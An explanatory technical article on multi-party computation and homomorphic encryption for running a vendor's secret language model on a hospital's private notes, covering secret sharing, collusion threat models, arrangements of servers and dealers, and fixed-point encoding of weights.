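# Private inference with a third party's model: keeping both the weights and the user's data secret

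## Who must keep what secret, and how secret sharing does it

Private inference means running a trained machine-learning model on data that the people running it cannot read. In the two-sided version, the model is secret too. One organisation has trained the model and will not reveal its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Another has the data and will not reveal it. Both want the model's output on that data, but the available machines belong to people whom neither fully trusts. The main cryptographic tool for this is multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties follow a protocol to compute on secret inputs and learn only an agreed output. Many MPC systems for neural networks build on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined.

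A hospital wants to use a language model to flag possible drug reactions in its patient notes. The best model for the job has 7 billion weights and belongs to a vendor that sells access to it. The vendor is the model owner, whose weights must stay secret. The hospital employee who supplies the notes and receives the answer is the analyst (many papers say "client" or "data owner"). The computing parties are the servers that hold pieces of the weights and notes, called secret shares, and carry out the protocol.

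The analyst may learn the answer and whatever it reveals about the weights, but nothing more about them. The vendor may learn that someone ran a query and roughly how long the notes were, which is enough to send a bill, but not the notes or the answer. The computing parties should not learn the weights, the notes or the answer. They do know the model's architecture (the sequence of layers and their sizes), because they have to know which operations to carry out. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for testing models on private data, states this as a standing assumption of MPC. MPC is therefore less useful to a vendor whose advantage lies in an unusual design than to one that relies on expensive training.

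One organisation can fill two roles. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source privacy software, demonstrated this in *Encrypted Inference using ResNet-18*. The data owner and the model owner hold the shares themselves, and a third machine supplies random numbers. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) describes an arrangement in which clients split their data between two outside servers and can then go offline.

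### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

The hospital already encrypts its notes on its own disks and on the way to other organisations, which protects them from someone stealing a drive or tapping the line. But ordinary software computes on unencrypted numbers, so the server has to decrypt the notes before it can run the model's first layer, and whoever controls the server can then read them. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the operator of a computer can see all the data its machines process, and can also run a different program from the one the customer ordered and return false results. If the vendor is the operator, as with any model sold through an online interface, the vendor gets the notes in plain text however well the connection is encrypted.

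Moving the computation elsewhere only changes who is exposed. The vendor could send its weights to the hospital, but a copy of its main asset would then be on a computer it does not control, and it could not undo a leak. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and gave national security and preventing misuse as further reasons to guard weights. The vendor and the hospital could instead send the weights and the data to a third company, but that company would then hold both secrets.

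The remaining option is a contract in which the vendor promises to log nothing. Trask and colleagues object that even a sincere promise depends on nobody making a mistake, and that data can slip into a later training run by accident. A survey cited by Rajore and colleagues gives some evidence of how easily this happens. It found that 42% of the research papers it reviewed may have passed test questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through ordinary use, about 4.7 million samples from 263 test sets. However, the terms of those services allowed the company to reuse conversations, so the figure reflects careless defaults and does not show that vendors break their contracts.

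### Splitting a number into shares

Additive secret sharing does all arithmetic modulo a chosen number. If that number is 100, only the last two digits count. To share a weight of 7, the vendor draws a random number between 0 and 99, say 62, and sends it to computing party A. The vendor then sends party B 45, the number that must be added to 62 to get 7 modulo 100. Anyone with both numbers can recover the weight by computing 62 + 45 = 107 and dropping the hundred.

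Party A has 62 and wants to know the weight. If the weight were 8, B would hold 46. If it were 0, B would hold 38. Each of the hundred possible weights goes with exactly one share for B, and since the vendor drew 62 at random, A's share is no evidence for any of them. The same holds for B and its 45. A single share contains no information about the weight, so neither party could work it out from its own share, even with a faster computer.

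OpenMined's *What is Secure Multi-Party Computation?* accordingly lists safety from computationally powerful adversaries, such as intelligence agencies, among the method's advantages. That is right for shares drawn with true randomness, but working systems are a little weaker. *CRYPTEN* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021), a software library for MPC from Facebook's AI researchers, produces its shares with a pseudorandom generator, so secrecy also depends on nobody being able to predict the generator's output. Otherwise, its method is the same as the toy example, with larger numbers and any number of parties. The shares of a value x add up to x modulo Q, where Q is 2 to the power 64 for a 64-bit representation.

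The parties can add two secret numbers without communicating. Let the hospital's input be 5, which the analyst splits into 91 for A and 14 for B. Party A adds its two shares, 62 + 91 = 153, and keeps 53, the remainder modulo 100. Party B adds 45 + 14 = 59. The two results sum to 112, which is 12 modulo 100, the sum of 7 and 5. Neither party knows the 7, the 5 or the 12. The parties can also multiply a secret by a publicly known number without communicating, since each multiplies its own share by that number.

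Multiplying two secrets is harder. Written out in shares, the product is

7 × 5 = (62 + 45) × (91 + 14) = 62 × 91 + 45 × 14 + 62 × 14 + 45 × 91.

Party A can compute 62 × 91 alone, and party B can compute 45 × 14. Modulo 100, these are 42 and 30, which add up to 72, but the right answer is 35. The sum leaves out the last two products, each of which needs one number from A and one from B. A cannot send B its 62, because B could add its own 45 and learn the weight. So the parties have to exchange disguised versions of their numbers, using up random values they received beforehand. Nearly all the work in a language model is multiplying weights by data, and here both are secret, so the resources needed depend heavily on the traffic between the computing parties.

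In principle, addition and multiplication are enough for the rest. Knott and colleagues build every operation in their library from these two, some by approximation. After the last layer, A and B each hold a share of the answer and send it to the analyst, who adds the two shares to get the answer.

### The trusted helper

A single share contains no information, but the parties exchange millions of messages, and one of those might reveal something. Cryptographers therefore define security by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary helper whom nobody can bribe or break into. The vendor gives the helper its weights, the hospital gives it the notes, and the helper runs the model, gives the answer to the analyst and forgets everything. A protocol is secure if an attacker can learn or achieve no more in the real protocol than it could with the helper in place.

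The usual way to prove this is to write a simulator, a program that receives only what the helper would have given the attacker and produces messages the attacker cannot tell from real ones. If the simulator can forge the messages without knowing the secret, the real messages did not contain the secret in any usable form. Mohassel and Zhang's helper stores what each client uploads, computes a function when a server requests it, and sends each client its own result. Their proof covers an attacker who controls any number of clients and one of the two servers, provided that everyone follows the protocol and the two servers do not pool their shares.

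The definition lets a hospital manager ask whether she would be content if the helper existed, which she can answer without understanding the cryptography. She might not be content in several respects.

The helper runs whatever weights it receives. If the vendor supplies last year's model, or a cheaper one a tenth the size, the helper correctly computes that model's answer. A good model that misreads a note will also misread it under MPC, and fewer people will be able to notice the mistake.

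The helper also cannot tell whether the notes are real. Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), the paper that opened the field, observes that no protocol can stop a participant from behaving as if it held a different input. A protocol can at most rule out every other kind of cheating. An analyst could therefore send invented notes, chosen to reveal information about the weights. *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption* (Orlandi, Piva and Barni, 2007) takes precautions against a user who submits fake data to learn the network's secrets.

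The helper gives the analyst the model's answer by design, and that answer can reveal the weights. Suppose the vendor's whole model multiplies the input by a secret weight, 7. An analyst who submits the number 1 gets back 7 and has learned the whole model from one query, even though the protocol is perfectly secure. An analyst couldn't read off 7 billion weights this way, but the security definition doesn't limit what an analyst can work out from many answers.

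### From locks and millionaires to neural networks

Secret sharing is older than secure computation. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With physical locks, this takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the value of a random polynomial at zero, and each person gets a different point on the polynomial. A set number of points determines the polynomial and therefore the secret, while one fewer leaves every value of the secret equally likely. In the additive scheme, recovering the secret always takes every share. G. R. Blakley published a different scheme in the same year as Shamir.

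Three years later Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without disclosing anything else, and showed that a solution exists for any function of two private inputs. One of his applications was querying a database without the operator learning the query or the person asking learning anything about the contents beyond the answer. The hospital's problem is the same, with a neural network in place of the database.

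It took decades for anyone to compute on secret shares at a useful scale. In 2007, Orlandi and colleagues set out to protect the user's data, the network's weights and its activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers. They used encryption that permits computation on encrypted values and deliberately avoided MPC. The first two-server systems handled linear regression. Mohassel and Zhang extended the approach to training neural networks. Training a network with three layers and 266 neurons took them 21,000 seconds, almost six hours. They mention in a footnote that the trained model can stay in shares, so that no server sees it.

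### Who wants it

By 2021, "model hiding" was the name for an arrangement in which one party applies another's trained model to its own data while both model and data stay private. OpenMined's *CrypTen Integration into PySyft*, which connects the library by Knott and colleagues to OpenMined's own software, lists this among the uses. It says a model may need hiding because it is proprietary, because it was expensive to produce, or because people who can inspect its weights could attack it more easily. In the accompanying demonstration, Alice holds the weights, Bob holds the data, and the person who starts the computation has neither. Such private computation was slow at the time. OpenMined's image-labelling demonstration took 313 seconds to tell bees from ants in two pictures.

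These demonstrations involved nothing confidential. The best-documented case with real secrets on both sides comes from the testing of AI models. An outside evaluator wants to keep its test questions from the developer, because a model trained on them will score too well, and the developer wants to keep its weights from the evaluator. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with both kept secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class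 AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material (the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset).

The Gemini test used an enclave instead of secret shares. An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. The evaluators still had to trust Google on some points. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that part of the code running Gemini was closed to inspection, and that Google's own service signed and verified the evidence of what the enclave was running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) had also proposed enclaves for safety tests, with more emphasis on proving to outsiders that a test ran as described. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined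 on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

Speed is probably a major reason for choosing enclaves. Rajore and colleagues timed the same kind of private test on Llama2-7B, an open model of the same size as the hospital vendor's. A sample of 100 tokens (word fragments) took 0.053 seconds on a machine that both sides trusted and 0.054 seconds in an enclave. Under MPC, with one machine for the model owner and one for the owner of the test data, it took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long. At that rate the hospital could process about 290 very short notes an hour, provided it needs only a one-word answer for each, such as "yes" or "no".

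## Choosing the computing parties and the threat model

In the private test on Llama2-7B, each side ran one of the two machines. They could instead have hired two or three outside companies, or a single one that worked on encrypted data. The choice determines who would have to conspire to read the weights or the notes. It goes together with a threat model, which defines how many parties an attacker may control and how badly those parties may behave.

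A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, like an administrator who copies log files but leaves the software alone. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, for example by sending false numbers or stopping halfway. Collusion means that parties assumed to be separate pool their shares or other knowledge. Even semi-honest parties can collude, since two servers can follow every step of the protocol and afterwards share what they saw.

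Protection against malicious parties comes in several strengths. Under security with abort, the honest parties stop when they detect cheating, so a cheater can deny everyone the answer but learns no secret. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, describes two stronger guarantees. Fairness means that either all parties get the output or none do, and guaranteed output delivery means that the honest parties always get the correct result. The systems it lists with these guarantees have three or four servers and tolerate one corrupt server. They depend on an honest majority, meaning that the attacker controls fewer than half of the computing parties. A two-party system has no honest majority if either party is corrupt.

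### The vendor and the hospital compute together

In the simplest arrangement, the only computing parties are the vendor and the hospital, each running one machine. In *OptiPrime* (2026), the weights never leave the vendor's server, and intermediate values pass between the two sides only in encrypted or secret-shared form. *SecureRouter* (2026) instead splits each secret value into two shares, one for the user and one for the model provider.

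The vendor and the hospital are the only parties that could collude, and collusion would reveal the weights or the notes only if their owner chose to share them. Neither side has to trust a third organisation, which is a large advantage.

In return, the hospital has to take part in the whole computation, and the run stops if either machine fails. The burden depends on the hospital's hardware. *CrypTorch* (Liu, Tan and Maeng, 2025) distinguishes protocols between a powerful server and a weak device, such as a phone, from protocols between equally powerful servers. The second kind is generally faster, and the user can run one of the servers, so a hospital willing to buy a suitable machine can use this kind.

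The semi-honest assumption is harder to defend here because each side wants something the other has. Mann and colleagues describe a compromise, MUSE, which assumes a semi-honest server and a malicious client. Its designers reason that clients are more numerous, less regulated and less well protected than service providers.

### Two outside servers, with or without a dealer

The vendor and the hospital can instead split their secrets between two outside servers, A and B, and go offline, as Mohassel and Zhang's clients do. Mann and colleagues suggest using two competing cloud providers. Neither server learns anything alone, but together they can recover the weights and the notes of every hospital that has used the service. If B disappears, the run stops and A's share of the weights is useless.

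Many systems get the random numbers needed for multiplication from a dealer, a helper that produces them and sends each server its part. The dealer never receives the weights or the notes, but both sides still have to trust it. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models on two servers, has the servers open a masked value, which means combining their shares so that both can see it. The mask is a random number added to the secret. If the secret is 7 and the mask is 55, both servers see 62, which reveals nothing about the secret. But the dealer knows the mask, and if it tells server A, A can subtract 55 from 62 to get the secret.

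The dealer and either server can therefore read together what A and B could read together, so adding a dealer raises the number of dangerous pairs of organisations from one to three. A dishonest dealer acting alone could also spoil the answers by handing out faulty numbers.

Ma and colleagues assume a "conceptual dealer" but leave open who should run it. Mann and colleagues mention running it in trusted hardware for extra assurance. The two servers can instead generate the random numbers together, using homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer (a protocol in which one party picks one of the other's values without revealing which). This removes the dealer but adds preparatory work.

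### Three servers with replicated shares

A third server can take part in the computation itself. In *CRYPTGPU*, Tan, Knott and colleagues split each secret into three shares and give each server two of them. For example, the vendor could split the weight 7 into 62, 20 and 25, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. Server 1 gets 62 and 20, server 2 gets 20 and 25, and server 3 gets 25 and 62. Each server lacks one share, so it learns nothing about the weight.

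The overlap makes multiplication easier. The product of two values, each split into three shares, is a sum of nine smaller products, and each server holds the shares it needs to compute three of them. The servers don't need a dealer and only have to mask their results before passing them on, using random numbers generated from keys they exchanged at the start.

Any two of the three servers together hold all three shares and can read everything. Three servers are therefore no harder to corrupt than two, since any of the three possible pairs could collude. Tan and colleagues therefore promise security against only one semi-honest server.

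If one server drops out, the other two can still combine their shares to recover the weights, so the vendor's upload isn't lost. But they can't continue the computation with the same protocol. Multiplying the weights by another secret requires multiplying each one's share in 62's position by the other's share in 25's position. Without server 3, nobody can compute these products, because server 1 has only the first of these two kinds of share and server 2 has only the second.

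### Many servers with Shamir sharing

Most secure computation protocols for neural networks support at most four parties. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, use Shamir secret sharing to support more. It encodes the secret in a polynomial of degree *d*, so recovering the secret takes *d* + 1 servers. With eleven servers and *d* = 5, any six can together read the weights, but five learn nothing. If a different organisation runs each server, six organisations would have to collude, which is much harder to arrange than collusion between two.

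Zhang and colleagues then use packed Shamir sharing, in which one polynomial carries *k* secrets at once. This reduces traffic because one share replaces several, but it also lowers the number of colluders the system can withstand from *d* to *d* − *k* + 1. With three weights per polynomial, the eleven-server system is safe against three colluders instead of five. Four colluders could work out one linear equation relating the three weights in each pack, five could work out two, and six could recover all three weights.

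Dropouts disrupt computation more than storage. If five of the eleven servers drop out, the remaining six can still recover the weights. But multiplying two shared values produces a polynomial of degree 2*d, here 10, which takes eleven points to determine. With exactly eleven servers, a single absence therefore halts the run. With thirteen, the run can continue if two fail, unless one of them is the server that collects and redistributes the intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues assume semi-honest parties and tested image-recognition networks, so a vendor with a language model would be going beyond what they tested.

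### One server and homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a server compute on encrypted values without decrypting them. In *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the user encrypts a query, the server runs the model on it, and only the user can decrypt the answer. Because there is no second server, the user does not have to assume that servers won't collude.

The server holds the weights in readable form, which is fine if the server belongs to the vendor. If the vendor rents it from an outside host, the host can copy the weights, because the scheme encrypts only the user's values. Jayashankar and colleagues' threat model also does not cover wrong answers from a malicious server.

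The vendor could encrypt the weights too. If it used the analyst's key and the host passed on the encrypted weights, the analyst could decrypt the whole model. If everything were encrypted under the vendor's key, the vendor could decrypt the notes. The survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) describes ways for each side to keep its own key. In one, two servers convert the encrypted values from one key to another, which again is secure only if the servers don't collude.

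Multi-key encryption works with one server. As Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) explain in *SONNI*, the vendor encrypts the weights under its key and the analyst encrypts the notes under another. The host multiplies them, and the result is encrypted under both keys. The vendor applies its key to get a partial decryption, which reveals nothing by itself, and sends it to the analyst, who completes the decryption with their own key and reads the answer. A vendor with many customers doesn't need to re-encrypt its model for each one. *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019) proposes a lasting joint key for a group of model owners, with the client's key added only when a request comes in.

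This protects the weights from a curious host, but Sperling and Kulkarni found a simple attack that a malicious host can use. The host returns the encrypted weights instead of the answer. The vendor sees only an encrypted result, so it can't tell the difference and applies its key as usual. The analyst then finishes the decryption and gets a piece of the model, and can repeat this to get the rest. The vendor can't read the result first to prevent this, because the result is the hospital's secret. Sperling and Kulkarni propose mixing hidden test computations in with the real one.

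In the table of arrangements, "learns" means what the parties could work out by pooling what they hold, beyond what the answers reveal.

| Arrangement | Who holds what | Who learns the weights | Who learns the notes | If a party drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and hospital | Each has its own secret, and the other's only in shares or encrypted | Nobody without the vendor's help | Nobody without the hospital's help | The run stops |
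| Vendor and hospital, with a dealer | As above; the dealer knows the masks | Hospital + dealer | Vendor + dealer | The run stops; without the dealer, it can go on until the random numbers run out |
| Two outside servers | One share of everything each | Both servers | Both servers | The run stops |
| Two outside servers, with a dealer | As above; the dealer knows the masks | Any two of the three | Any two of the three | The run stops; without the dealer, it can go on until the random numbers run out |
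| Three servers, replicated shares | Two of the three shares each | Any two | Any two | The run stops, but the other two can recover the weights |
| Many servers, Shamir shares (*k* = 1 without packing) | One point on each polynomial | Any *d* + 1; with packing, *d* − *k* + 2 learn something | The same | The run can go on while 2*d* + 1 servers remain |
| One outside host, HE, readable weights | The host has the weights and the encrypted notes | The host alone | Nobody without the analyst's key | The run stops |
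| One outside host, HE, two keys | The host has only encrypted values | Host + analyst, if the host cheats | Nobody without the analyst's key | The run stops; without the vendor, nobody can decrypt the answer |

### How spreading the weights can backfire

A large model may not fit on one machine, but a protocol that is secure with one server may not stay secure when the model is spread over several. *SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) shows this for DELPHI, a protocol between a user and one server. In DELPHI, the user chooses a random mask for each layer, and the server sees the layer's input only with the mask subtracted.

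Suppose server A holds the early layers and server B holds the later ones. The obvious way to extend DELPHI is to run it between the user and A, then between A and B, with A in the user's role. This lets the user disconnect after the first half, but it also lets A and B recover the user's input if they collude. In the second half, A alone supplies the masks and B has the masked value, so together they can recover the true intermediate result. Because they also have the early layers in readable form, they can then use a known attack to work back to the input. In ordinary DELPHI, the server can't do this because only the user has the mask. A vendor that owns both A and B can do it alone.

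Chen and Khisti's design has three servers. The vendor's server keeps the early layers, and two external servers hold random shares of the later ones. The user supplies the mask at the handover to the external servers. All three servers contribute to every later mask, so no two of them can remove one. The servers also divide the decryption key among themselves, since anyone who held the whole key could read the others' contributions. The user's input is then safe from any two semi-honest servers, provided the attacker doesn't also control the user.

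The weights get less protection. The two external servers hold complementary shares of the later layers, so they could pool them to recover those weights in full. The stated goal is only that colluding servers should not learn an honest party's parameters, which protects the vendor's early layers. In the configuration that was fastest for the user, the vendor's server kept just two layers. This may be acceptable for a user worried about privacy, but the vendor would have to trust the two external hosts not to pool their shares of nearly the whole model.

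### What makes non-collusion credible

*Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on private evaluation of decision trees, describes the non-collusion assumption as inherent in two-server protocols. A better protocol can't remove it, because the two servers can always recover the secret by combining their shares.

Collusion also leaves no trace. At 64 bits per weight, each server's share of the vendor's model takes up 56 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If an employee of each host copies its share, the two of them can recover the weights by adding the shares together on a home computer. The servers still exchange the same messages and the analyst still gets correct answers, so the vendor and the hospital have nothing to inspect. The hosts could also combine their shares years later, for instance after one has bought the other. Checks that catch incorrect computation don't help, since both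 servers followed the protocol.

The case for trusting the servers not to collude therefore rests on their circumstances. *P²RAG* (2026), on private document search, cites a 2011 statement by Microsoft researchers that collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or against the parties' business interests. The researchers add that attackers who break into two systems independently may have no chance to coordinate. *Prism* (2021), on computing over several owners' databases, gives similar reasons and adds jurisdictional boundaries. A court order that forces one host to hand over its share may not bind a host abroad.

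*MORSE* (2024) argues more specifically that if a cloud provider reveals its shares to a competitor, the competitor gains evidence of a data leak. It could then invoke privacy law against the provider and take over its customers. This gives a provider good reason not to propose collusion to a stranger, but the reason is weaker once both want to collude, because each then holds evidence against the other and neither has any reason to use it.

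Some designers try to enforce the separation between servers. *Cryptε* (2019), a system for private statistics, suggests strict legal agreements, a hardware enclave for one of the servers, or a mediator who watches the traffic between them. With a language model, a mediator would have trouble spotting a few extra messages because the traffic is heavy and looks random by design. Liu and colleagues measured 2.1 gigabytes of communication for one input to BERT-Base, a small language model. The servers in *Silent Guardians* don't need to communicate with each other, which makes unauthorised contact easier to notice.

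Companies already use such separation in products. According to *P²RAG*, the messaging service Signal uses enclaves from different hardware makers so users don't have to trust a single manufacturer. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase divides trust between its own server and the user's device.

Coinbase's example suggests that a vendor does best to run one of the servers itself. With two servers and no dealer, nobody could then reconstruct the weights without the vendor's share. The secrecy of the notes would depend entirely on the other server, so the hospital should choose it. With three replicated servers, running one doesn't protect the weights, because the other two can still reconstruct them together. It also leaves the vendor needing only one accomplice to read the notes.

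### What stays visible

Even if nobody colludes, the parties learn a good deal from the structure of the computation. *SecMoE* (2026) treats the whole architecture as public, including the activation functions. It is designed for mixture-of-experts models, in which only some sub-networks process each word fragment. The number of sub-networks is public, but the selection is kept secret because it depends on the text. Liu and colleagues protect only the data values and do not hide the shapes of the arrays or the pattern of computation.

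Mann and colleagues attribute much of this to interaction. A client that takes part in every layer learns how many there are and what they do. Protocols in which the client only sends an encrypted input and receives an encrypted output can hide the architecture from the client, but many of their designers don't try to. Jayashankar and colleagues treat the architecture as public, along with the model's identity, the input length and the number of tokens in the answer.

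The last of these matters for the hospital because output length can reveal a diagnosis. If the model writes "none" for a harmless note and a paragraph when it finds a drug reaction, anyone who can count the output tokens can tell which patients had a reaction without decrypting anything. The hospital should ask for fixed-length answers. It can also pad its notes to a standard length, though this adds computation. The servers also see how many queries arrive and when. A burst at three in the morning might point to an emergency, so sending the notes in constant-size batches at fixed times would be safer.

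### What existing systems protect

Published systems don't all offer the same protection. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (October 2026), Das, Azad and Saxena audited 62 systems for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They found that 49 protect both the input and the model, where "model" means only the weights. Of the 62, 55 assume semi-honest parties, 4 defend against malicious ones, and 3 have an unclear threat model.

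Das and colleagues classed 27 systems as two-party and 16 as client-server. Six use several servers, six use a helper such as a dealer, and seven have some other arrangement. As a check, they had a language model extract the same facts independently. Its answers matched theirs on the protected assets in 94% of papers and on the type of attacker in 87%, but on the arrangement of parties in only 63%, so the counts of arrangements are rougher than the others.

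Of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems, 1,422 differ in the attackers they assume or in how they arrange the parties. One system may be faster than another simply because its users have to trust more people.

A vendor should read the threat model first. In FuseFSS, Ma and colleagues treat the architecture and weights as public unless stated otherwise, and their examples of private input include medical notes. This would suit a hospital using an open model, but it would expose a vendor's secret model. Their method can also work with secret-shared weights, so the vendor has to check that the system it installs uses them and that any quoted speed was measured with them.

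### A choice for the hospital

The two computing parties should be server A, run by the vendor, and server B, run by the hospital, with an independent dealer such as a university computing centre. The vendor and the hospital have no reason to worry that A and B will collude, because each would be giving away its own secret. No outside company holds a share of the weights or the notes. This arrangement fits the advice of Das and colleagues, who recommend two-party protocols that protect both input and model when the weights must stay private, and a helper when the parties can accept one, since it makes some steps more efficient.

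The dealer is the weak point because it could read the weights by colluding with the hospital, or the notes by colluding with the vendor. The hospital and vendor therefore both have to approve it, and neither should be its main source of income. If they can't agree on a dealer, A and B can generate the random numbers themselves, though this takes more work.

Semi-honest security is reasonable for a trial with invented notes. It is too weak for a commercial service, where a hospital employee might tamper with server B to steal a valuable model, or the vendor might run a cheaper model than the one it sold.

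A hospital that can't run its own server could rent B from a cloud company with no ties to the vendor. The vendor's position would hardly change, because it would still run A. The hospital would have to trust the cloud company never to give the vendor B's shares of the notes, and would have no way to tell if the company did.

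## Encoding the weights and sharing them in advance

With server A at the vendor, server B at the hospital and an independent dealer in place, the vendor prepares its model once, before any note arrives. It turns every weight into a whole number, splits that number into two shares and gives one to each server. It can then lock the original weights away, because even its own server A needs only one share of each weight.

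### Turning weights into whole numbers

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, but weights are fractions such as 0.7312. Computers normally store fractions in floating point, where each number has its own scale, but floating-point arithmetic on shares is very slow. In *SoK*, a review of the alternatives, Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle (2025) count 49 rounds of messages for one floating-point addition in the best protocol. Servers can add fixed-point numbers, which all have the same scale, without exchanging any messages.

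To encode a weight in fixed point, the vendor picks a number of fractional bits, *f*, and computes

encoded weight = round(weight × 2^*f*) mod 2^64.

With *f* = 12, the multiplier is 4,096. The weight 0.7312 gives 2994.9952, which rounds to 2995. The weight −0.25 gives −1024, which becomes 2^64 − 1024. The lower half of the range represents zero and the positive numbers, and the upper half represents the negative ones. Decoding subtracts 2^64 from numbers in the upper half, then divides every number by 4,096. 2995 decodes to 0.731201, an error of about a millionth. Very small weights lose more relative precision because the step between neighbouring values is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, so a weight of 0.0001 becomes zero.

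Multiplying two encoded numbers also multiplies their scales. The product 2995 × (−1024) is −3,066,880, which has a scale of 2^24 instead of 2^12. The servers therefore divide by 4,096, a step called truncation, and get −749, which decodes to −0.1829, compared with the true product of −0.1828. In a matrix product, Tan and colleagues truncate only the final sums, which saves a lot of work.

### How many fractional bits

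More fractional bits represent the weights more accurately but leave less room for large results. Before truncation, a product has 2*f* fractional bits and one sign bit, which leaves 63 − 2*f* of the 64 bits for the whole part. A result whose whole part doesn't fit wraps around the modulus and comes out wrong.

Problems start well before that point, because truncating without any messages between the servers sometimes fails. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, which Mohassel and Zhang introduced. One server divides its share, while the other negates its share, divides it, and negates the result.

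Suppose the modulus is 1,000 and the servers want to divide a secret 70 by 10. If A holds 620 and B holds 450, A divides its share to get 62. B negates 450 to get 550, divides that to get 55, and negates the result to get 945. The sum is 1,007, which is 7 modulo 1,000, the correct answer. But if A holds 30 and B holds 40, A gets 3 and B gets 904, so the result is 907 instead of 7.

The method fails whenever A's share is smaller than the secret, which happens here 70 times in 1,000. In general, Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues explain in *Supplemental Material for CRYPTEN*, the chance of failure with two parties is the encoded value divided by the modulus. Each extra fractional bit makes an encoded product four times as large, and failure therefore four times as likely. The chances of failure for a 64-bit modulus are as follows.

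| Fractional bits | Step between values | Largest result before overflow | Chance that truncating a product of size 1 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00024 | 550 billion | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 16 | 0.000015 | 2.1 billion | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 8.4 million | 1 in 17 million |
| 26 | 0.000000015 | 2,048 | 1 in 4,096 |

A failure does far more damage than rounding, shifting the result by about a trillion at 12 bits. Failures also accumulate, because a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, needs about 1.4 million truncations per token for its matrix products alone. If the results are around 1 in size, 16 bits would give roughly one failure every 3,000 tokens, and 20 bits would give one every dozen tokens.

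These failures are easy to miss in testing. According to Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues, the designers of a system called Piranha recommended 26 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring. A later group found that the Piranha experiments had hidden the failures by not using random values. That group suggested 15 bits, and many systems use 12 to 16.

*High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) describes training that required over 7 billion secure multiplications. At that scale, even rare failures were a concern, because one could replace a weight with a random number from which the training would never recover. The designers used 10 to 12 fractional bits and found that 12 gave the same accuracy as ordinary computation. A failure does less harm in inference, because the stored weights don't change and it spoils only one answer.

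But 12 bits may be too few for a deep network, where rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Tan and colleagues compared the outputs of private and ordinary inference for a shallow and a deep image-recognition network. With 12 to 14 bits, the average error was around 1% for the shallow network and almost 5% for the deep one. The deep network needed at least 15 bits to keep its error under 1%, and 20 bits brought it under 0.02%. They saw no loss of accuracy with 20 bits on 100 test images, so the failure rates estimated above may be too pessimistic for some networks.

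The closest precedent for the hospital is *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which ran LLaMA-7B itself on three servers. It used 18 fractional bits, and in the published example the model produced exactly the same tokens as the ordinary version.

The vendor could reasonably start with 16 to 18 bits and a safer form of truncation. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues describe variants that need at most one spare bit but require more messages between the servers. The vendor should test its choice with properly random shares, on invented notes for which it already has the ordinary model's answers.

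### Splitting the weights and sending them

The vendor splits each encoded weight as in the examples modulo 100, but draws the random numbers from 0 to 2^64 − 1. With two servers, B gets the random number and A gets the share that depends on the weight. With three replicated shares, two are random and the third depends on the weight.

Sharing makes the model much bigger. In the usual 16-bit format, 7 billion weights take up 14 GB. A share of a single weight can be any number below the modulus, so it takes 8 bytes even if the weight is zero, and it can't be compressed because it is random. One share of the whole model is therefore 56 GB. Under three-party replication, each server holds two shares, or 112 GB. Dong and colleagues used servers with a terabyte of memory each. They also had to add automatic splitting, because standard software for packaging data could not handle pieces over 2 GB.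 At that limit, one share of the vendor's model has to be split into 28 pieces.

A smaller modulus would shrink the shares. Tan and colleagues concluded in 2021 that 32 bits were no longer enough for deep networks. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues have since matched ordinary accuracy with 32-bit shares on VGG-16, a large image-recognition network, by using different kinds of truncation in different layers. If this also worked for a language model, each share would be 28 GB. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) uses 1-bit weights and 4-bit intermediate values, but this required training the model for that precision.

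The vendor can avoid sending most of this data. B's share is random, so the vendor can generate it from a short seed with a pseudorandom generator and send B only the seed. B runs the same generator and gets the same 7 billion numbers. *VDAF* (Barnes, 2026), a draft internet standard for adding up private measurements, uses this method, giving one server a full-length share and each of the others a 32-byte seed.

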